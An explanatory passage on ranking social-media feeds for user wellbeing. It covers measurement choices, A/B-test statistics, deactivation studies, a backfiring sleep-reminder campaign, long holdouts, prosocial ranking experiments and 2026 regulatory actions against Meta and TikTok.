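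Marta would find it hard to notice if such an agent interpreted "fewer quarrels" loosely. In the value experiment, people who had set several sliders misidentified their own feed in more than a third of trials, even with X's ranking beside it. An outside audit would be more likely to detect the problem. Researchers could copy one viewing history to many accounts, as Kaplan and colleagues did on TikTok, then give half of the accounts a written instruction and count how many quarrels each group is shown over the following weeks.

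## Making wellbeing the objective

Marta's feed could pass such an audit and still leave her worse off, because she might have asked for the wrong things or lost sleep watching the right ones. To rank by welfare itself, a platform would need to measure how well its users' lives are going and trace changes in that measure back to the items it showed them.

### What the platform would have to measure

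What to measure depends on whether welfare consists in pleasure, in fulfilled desires or in a list of goods.

If welfare is pleasure, the platform should ask users how they feel at random moments of the day, including when the app is closed. If welfare is getting what one would want on reflection, the platform needs users' considered judgments. In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray and colleagues suggest showing users a summary of the past month's recommendations and viewing, giving them time to think about it, and then asking them to rate how well it matches their goals. If welfare is having goods such as health, friendship and knowledge, the platform should find out how long users sleep, how often they see friends and what they know, whether or not these things make them happy.

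These measurements can disagree about the same evening:

| What Marta watches | Pleasure | Desire on reflection | List of goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarrels until 2 a.m. | Better that night, worse the next day | Worse, since she wants fewer | Worse, since she loses sleep |
| A grim documentary about a war | Worse | Better, if she wants to be informed | Better, since she learns something |
| Dogs on skateboards, on a Sunday afternoon | Better | About the same | About the same |

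A feed trained only on Marta's mood might therefore show her dogs indefinitely and never the documentary.

Governments that measure wellbeing usually avoid choosing a single account of what it is. According to Stray and colleagues, governments' sets of measures combine reported feelings ("I am tired"), reported facts ("I went to work today") and statistics such as the unemployment rate, and an engineering standard collects the measures most relevant to AI. But a ranking objective needs one score, so someone has to decide how much an hour of sleep counts against a better mood. They can't infer that from the interaction log, just as they couldn't infer how many likes a reply is worth.

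One objection is that this is paternalistic, because a company would be deciding what is good for people. The objection is strongest against a list of goods, since Marta could be worse off according to the list even when she is happy and has no regrets. It is weaker against a standard based on what she would want on reflection, because that standard is her own, although the company still decides when she has reflected enough. A rule against late viewing would also be wrong for a nurse who comes off shift at 1 a.m. and wants an hour of videos before bed.

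DiResta and Stray, who created MySky, reply in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* that "there is no value-free algorithm in the first place". This is true because ranking by engagement already reflects a view of what deserves people's attention. But that doesn't entitle a company to replace that view with whichever one its designers prefer. Stray and colleagues warn that current practice favours the designers' own moral views and the problems they happen to notice.

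One alternative comes from a volunteer food delivery service. Drivers, donors, recipients and staff helped researchers build a model of each person's preferences, and a new system counted each model's preferences as a vote on how to share out deliveries. The system distributed food better than before, and people considered it fairer. A feed could also let each user choose her own measure of wellbeing, so Marta could pick sleep and the nurse could pick something else. That would answer most of the objection for adults, though few people use the controls they already have.

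### One answer for 5,460 videos

Even if everyone agreed on a measure of wellbeing, it would not show which videos helped or harmed a user. A user in the Kuaishou log sees about 130 videos a day, or 5,460 in six weeks. If the app then asks Marta how satisfied she is with her life, it gets one number for all of those videos, and that number also depends on her job, her health and her family. By contrast, the log records a play time for every video within minutes.

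A/B tests avoid part of this problem by comparing averages across large groups, so differences in people's jobs and health roughly cancel out. But Cunningham and colleagues report that even significant changes to ranking have typically moved broad measures such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations over six weeks. On a ten-point scale of life satisfaction with a standard deviation of 2, that is less than a tenth of a point.

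For an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of d standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, a test with two equal groups needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

people in each group:

| True effect, in standard deviations | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1,570 |
| 0.05 | 6,270 |
| 0.02 | 39,200 |
| 0.005 | 627,200 |

These sample sizes include only people who answer. If only 2% did, as in the satisfaction surveys described earlier, a platform would have to ask nearly two million people in each group to detect an effect of 0.02. It could do that for an occasional major change, but hardly for every adjustment of a weight.

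In 2018, Facebook changed its ranking to favour "meaningful social interactions", which Stray and colleagues call an explicit proxy for wellbeing. An internal survey of 100,000 people compared users who had the new ranking with a group that had gone without it for six months. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the survey found no difference in general wellbeing, although another test that year found 0.5% more people reporting the highest level of satisfaction with the product.

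The smallest average effect the survey would probably have detected depends on how the 100,000 people were split between the groups. With 50,000 in each, it would be 0.018 standard deviations. With only 5,000 in the comparison group, it would be about 0.041. Either way, the null result makes a large average benefit from the new ranking unlikely.

An Instagram study had a similar result. Hiding like counts reduced reports of negative social comparison (feeling worse after comparing oneself with others) by 2% but had no effect on general wellbeing. One platform at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop concluded that "a narrow scope works". For example, it is possible to reduce the number of strangers who contact teenagers, but hard to improve teenagers' overall wellbeing.

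### What a null result leaves open

Both groups in such a test still see a feed, and the two feeds are mostly the same. The difference between the groups therefore measures the effect of one change, and it can be zero even if both versions help people or both harm them. Like the experiments on political attitudes, the test also does not measure any effect of ranking on what people post.

Averages can also hide harm to a minority. If a change lowered wellbeing by half a standard deviation among 4% of users and didn't affect the rest, the average would fall by only 0.02 standard deviations. Cunningham and colleagues note that diet videos may be harmless to most people but dangerous to someone with an eating disorder. They also mention a YouTube project that aimed to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users most exposed to it, instead of reducing the average. Focusing on the most exposed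 users is more sensible for harms of this kind.

Experiments in which people leave a platform altogether have found clearer effects. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. The users' reported wellbeing rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, but they knew less about the news. They were better off by the measure of pleasure but had less knowledge, which many lists of goods include.

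*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), a larger experiment before the 2020 election, found that emotional state improved by 0.06 standard deviations for users who deactivated Facebook and 0.04 for those who deactivated Instagram. Limiting use may help as well. In *No More FOMO*, Hunt, Marx and colleagues (2018) asked some of their 143 undergraduate participants to limit Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat to ten minutes each a day. After three weeks, these students reported less loneliness and depression than those who used the apps as usual.

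Participants in these experiments knew what they had given up, which may have influenced their answers. Each also left while their friends stayed, so the results don't show what would happen if everybody left. When people choose for themselves whether to use social media, the pattern is the opposite: Scientific American mentions evidence that young people who use it in moderation have higher overall wellbeing than those who don't use it. But non-users may have fewer friends to follow in the first place, so this comparison is weaker evidence about causes than the experiments.

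The deactivation results help explain why tests of ranking changes find little effect on wellbeing. If deactivating Facebook changes average wellbeing by 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations, replacing one version of its feed with another will usually change it by less. A wellbeing survey can therefore show whether a platform as a whole is doing its users good, but it is a poor guide to how much weight the ranking should give a reply.

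### The sleep reminder

A platform could avoid the measurement problem by choosing an outcome that most people agree is good and promoting it directly. One of China's largest short-video apps, with more than 400 million daily users, tried this with sleep. It asked 28 celebrities to record videos of under thirty seconds telling viewers, as they would a friend, that it was late and time for bed.

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, analysed the campaign, which ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022. The app randomly assigned 10% of its users to receive it. Between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m., the ranking system added a small bonus to the score of every reminder video for these users:

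score = usual score + b

The bonus made a reminder more likely to reach a user's feed, and the app removed the bonus for that user once a reminder had appeared. The campaign therefore accounted for at most one of the roughly 400 videos that the app offers an average user each day. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the campaign group with 100,000 others. In the campaign group, 18.5% received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the others, who could still come across the videos without the bonus.

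| Outcome, compared with the other users | Campaign week | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Use between 1 and 5 a.m. | +14.75% | Still +3.6% in the eighth week |
| Overall use | +2.18% | About +0.8% to +1.0% for six weeks, then no clear effect |
| Live streams watched | No clear effect | No clear effect |

These figures are averages over the whole campaign group, most of whom never saw a reminder. Luo and colleagues estimate that people who saw one because of the campaign spent 93% more time on the app in those hours and 14% more overall. This effect is surprisingly large for one short video, but the groups had been alike in the week before, and users who never opened the app at night showed no effect, as one would expect if the campaign caused the increase.

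Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the ranking system learned from the response. Suppose that a video needs a score of 0.60 to enter Marta's feed:

1. A reminder by an actor would normally score 0.55. With a bonus of 0.10 it scores 0.65, so she sees it at 1:20 a.m.
2. She likes the actor and watches to the end, which adds a long view to the log.
3. At its next update, the system raises the score of similar videos for her from 0.55 to 0.62.
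4. The campaign ends and the bonus disappears, but those videos now enter her feed without it.

Before the campaign, the system had rarely shown some users this kind of video, so it had little evidence that they might like it until the reminders provided some.

The feeds changed as this explanation predicts. Over the following eight weeks, the share of recommendations for games rose by 3.9% and the share for anime by 2.5%, while the share for books fell by 2.4%. Categories gained more if, before the campaign, the people who watched them also tended to watch celebrity videos. Users also became more likely to play what the app offered, but that increase didn't follow the same pattern, as it probably would have if the celebrities had simply advertised their own kind of entertainment.

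This evidence is indirect because Luo and colleagues inferred from the feeds that the system had learned. They can't entirely rule out that a friendly message from a star made people fonder of the app in general, although fonder users would probably also have watched more live streams. The share of celebrity videos rose most among people who had previously seen a moderate number, for whom the system had most to learn, but the differences between those groups were not statistically significant.

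The study didn't measure sleep or wellbeing, so it can't show that anyone slept less. But the campaign increased late-night use, which it was meant to reduce. A bonus put the reminder in the feed, while the rest of the objective still rewarded viewing, and no part of the objective represented sleep. If Marta watched a reminder to the end, it counted as a success whether or not she then went to bed. If she did go to bed, a test of time spent would have counted the lost viewing against the campaign.

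The platform could have excluded reactions to the reminders from the training data. That would have prevented this feedback but would not have made the next night part of the system's objective. A stronger measure would penalize predicted viewing after the user's bedtime, so a video would score lower if it was likely to keep the user watching at 2 a.m. The user would have to set the bedtime; otherwise the nurse would lose her hour of videos.

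### Holdouts that last a year

A test that lasted only the campaign week would have missed the increase in late-night use two months later. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report from a working group at the Knight-Georgetown Institute, proposes much longer tests. Platforms would keep a group of users exempt from design changes for at least twelve months at a time, publish the combined results and let an independent auditor check them.

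A long holdout reveals slow effects, and it also measures the combined effect of many changes. Suppose a company makes 20 changes in a year, and each lowers wellbeing by 0.003 standard deviations. A test of any single change would need about 1.7 million people per group to detect the harm. If the effects add up to 0.06, comparing the holdout with other users at the end of the year would need only about 4,400 people per group. The company would then know to look for harmful changes, though the comparison wouldn't identify which ones they were.

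The holdout still compares this year's feed with last year's. If both keep Marta up until two, it will show no difference. The results also depend on what the company measures, so Moehring and colleagues want platforms to disclose their measures of long-term value and the targets they use to judge their product teams. At present, they write, companies reward those teams for short-term gains in use.

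The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) defines the goal as serving people's "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences". This is close to the account of welfare as what a person would want on reflection, and it lets each platform choose its own method. The institute considers settings and controls the best evidence of these preferences. Platforms without them can use the accounts a person follows, surveys, or predictions based on other people's answers. The institute would not accept engagement alone as proof that a feed serves its users.

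This relies heavily on controls that few people use. The institute's proposed check is more convincing. If many users report in an outside survey that they regret their time on a platform or have lost control of it, the platform is probably not giving them what they want in the long run. Regret is a useful warning sign, even though minimising it would be a poor goal.

### Recommending nothing

Most recommenders always recommend something, but in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, Uğurel and Yabe propose that a system should sometimes make no recommendation. They study recommendations of places to go, where a user who follows a bad suggestion has wasted a journey even if she leaves at once. Her net utility is what she gets from the visit minus the time and money she spends on travel.

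Their first rule allows a recommendation only if the probability that its net utility is at least zero exceeds a threshold. Suppose that an app is choosing a place for Marta on Friday evening, the threshold is 60%, and its estimates of net utility have a standard deviation of 2:

| Place | Expected enjoyment | Travel cost | Expected net utility | Chance that the trip is worth it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
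| Famous restaurant across town | 8 | 7.8 | 0.2 | 54% |
| Jazz club | 7 | 6 | 1 | 69% |
| Café round the corner | 5 | 3 | 2 | 84% |

An ordinary recommender that ranked by enjoyment would send her to the restaurant. The rule removes the restaurant, and the app ranks the remaining places as usual, so she gets the jazz club, although the café would have been better still. The rule therefore guards against bad outings but doesn't necessarily select the best one. A second rule compares each suggestion with the best place the user could have chosen, and drops the suggestion if her expected loss is too large.

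Uğurel and Yabe tested both rules on 250 simulated travellers in an artificial city:

| Recommender | Average net utility | Trips with negative utility | Travellers worse off than without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 41.5% | – |
| Ordinary | 0.089 | 36.7% | 39.7% |
| Worth the trip with a probability of 60% | 0.231 | 24.8% | 32.2% |
| Limited expected regret | 0.242 | 22.8% | 31.3% |
| Perfect knowledge of preferences | 0.377 | 17.6% | 27.8% |

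The regret rule closed about half the gap between the ordinary recommender and the one with perfect knowledge. It withheld 45% of possible recommendations, compared with 33% for the ordinary system. Stricter versions of both rules did worse because travellers had to rely more on their own choices, which were often poor. The simulation probably overstates how well the rules work, because the recommender calculates travel costs with the same formula that determines the travellers' utility. A real recommender would have to estimate how people value their time.

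Watching a video feed requires no journey, but it takes up time and sleep. Ending the session would be the equivalent of withholding a recommendation. In the earlier example of two selves, Marta wants five videos on average and watches nine, for a utility of 1. If the app stopped as soon as she had seen enough, her utility would be 5. The app can't observe that moment directly, and if it stopped too early, it would take away videos she wanted. It could ask her at the start how long she means to stay.

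### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the six-month experiment mentioned earlier, is the most ambitious public test of feeds built for something other than engagement. Stray and colleagues held a competition for new ranking methods, chose three entries and added two of their own. A browser extension then changed what participants saw on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025, during and after the US presidential election.

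Two of the methods moved posts up if a language model judged them constructive, for instance because they contained reasoning or compassion, and one of these also moved toxic posts down. A third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans. A fourth replaced them with posts likely to interest both sides. The fifth inserted news from 95 credible sources, up to 15% of the feed. The table shows the main results in standard deviations:

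| Ranking | Hostility between parties | Reported quality of experience |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive up, toxic down | −0.042 | No significant change |
| News added | −0.044 | −0.068 |
| Stereotypes challenged | No significant change | −0.064 |
| All five combined | −0.027 | −0.038 |

For all five combined, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, partly because people felt cooler towards their own party. In recent decades, the gap has grown by about that much every two and a half years. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

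The feeds had no detectable effect on wellbeing. The effect on hostility was near the limit of what the experiment could detect, so an equally small effect on wellbeing might have gone unnoticed. The experiment had ten preregistered main outcomes. If these were independent and the feeds affected none of them, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level. But all five methods moved hostility in the same direction, and two similar experiments had found reductions of 1 and 2.1 points, so the effect on hostility is probably real.

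How we judge these feeds depends on what we think is good for people. The one with added news reduced hostility but gave people worse experiences, perhaps because much news is unpleasant or because it displaced posts they valued. If wellbeing consists of a list of goods, knowledge might be one of them, but the feed didn't measurably improve people's knowledge of the news. Reducing hostility also mainly benefits society. A reader who becomes milder towards her opponents isn't necessarily better off, so a prosocial feed could differ from one that maximises its users' welfare.

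The method that ranked constructive posts higher and toxic ones lower worked best because it reduced hostility without significantly worsening users' experience. A platform that adopted it might see larger effects, because the extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones. People writing posts also had no reason to write differently for a few thousand readers.

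### Why a company would agree

The second main objection to a welfare objective is that companies depend on engagement. Part of the answer is that welfare and engagement often go together. In Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement*, Jonathan Stray argues that people who return to a product for months or years probably benefit from it. The earlier examples of YouTube's tabloid-style videos and Facebook's quality terms suggest that a company can lose usage in the first weeks but gain it later. In Facebook's test, the terms against clickbait and pages full of ads mattered most. According to Cunningham and colleagues, platforms also care about quality to satisfy advertisers, regulators and app stores.

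The Prosocial Ranking Challenge also offers some support. Four of its five methods increased the time people spent on X, which suggests that X's ranking had not already maximised it. Stray and colleagues conclude that some platforms could do better for society without hurting their business. On Facebook, though, the same kinds of change reduced use.

Reducing late-night viewing is harder to reconcile with a company's interests. If Marta stopped watching at midnight, the app would lose an hour of viewing each night, and may gain nothing later to make up for it. She might also spend that hour on a rival app, so the first company would lose viewing without improving her sleep. No company has much reason to limit late-night viewing on its own, so the remaining remedy is a rule that applies to all of them.

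A settlement between Meta and the attorneys general of most American states tries to create one. According to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026), a federal judge entered it on 26 August 2026. Meta admits no liability but will pay up to about $17 billion. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main terms for users under 18:

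- a limit of two hours a day, and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift
- no counts of likes or reactions
- the option of a feed without personalisation
- an independent auditor with access to the company's information.

Meta must also interrupt teenagers after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day. If Snap, TikTok and YouTube accept equivalent duties, the limit falls to one hour per app and the block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta (2026) says the protections "will only be truly effective" if TikTok and YouTube adopt them too. The reasoning about rivals is sound, though the claim also serves Meta's interests.

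The evidence for these terms varies. Instagram's own study suggests that hiding likes will slightly reduce unpleasant comparisons but leave general wellbeing unchanged. The nighttime block is more promising than the sleep reminder because it doesn't depend on how a teenager responds to a video. Paternalism is also less of a problem when protecting children than when protecting adults, and parents can overrule the limits.

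Within the two hours, however, Meta may still rank by engagement. Videos of at least 22 minutes don't count towards the limit, so a teenager who has used up the two hours on short clips can still watch a long one. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) objects that the company will go on selling young people's attention to advertisers. The privacy group EPIC calls the terms an improvement but notes that most resemble duties a growing number of states already impose.

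European regulators have gone further and criticised the recommender itself. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists TikTok's "highly personalised recommender system" alongside infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications. The preliminary breach is of the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reports that TikTok may have to introduce effective breaks, including at night, and that optional controls might not be enough. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

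In July 2026 the Commission reached a similar preliminary finding about Instagram and Facebook (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the finding's legal basis contestable. The changes the Commission wants from Meta include a "less engagement-oriented" recommender. Meta could comply by giving more weight to surveys, to users' instructions or to the accounts users follow, and Marta would get a different feed in each case.
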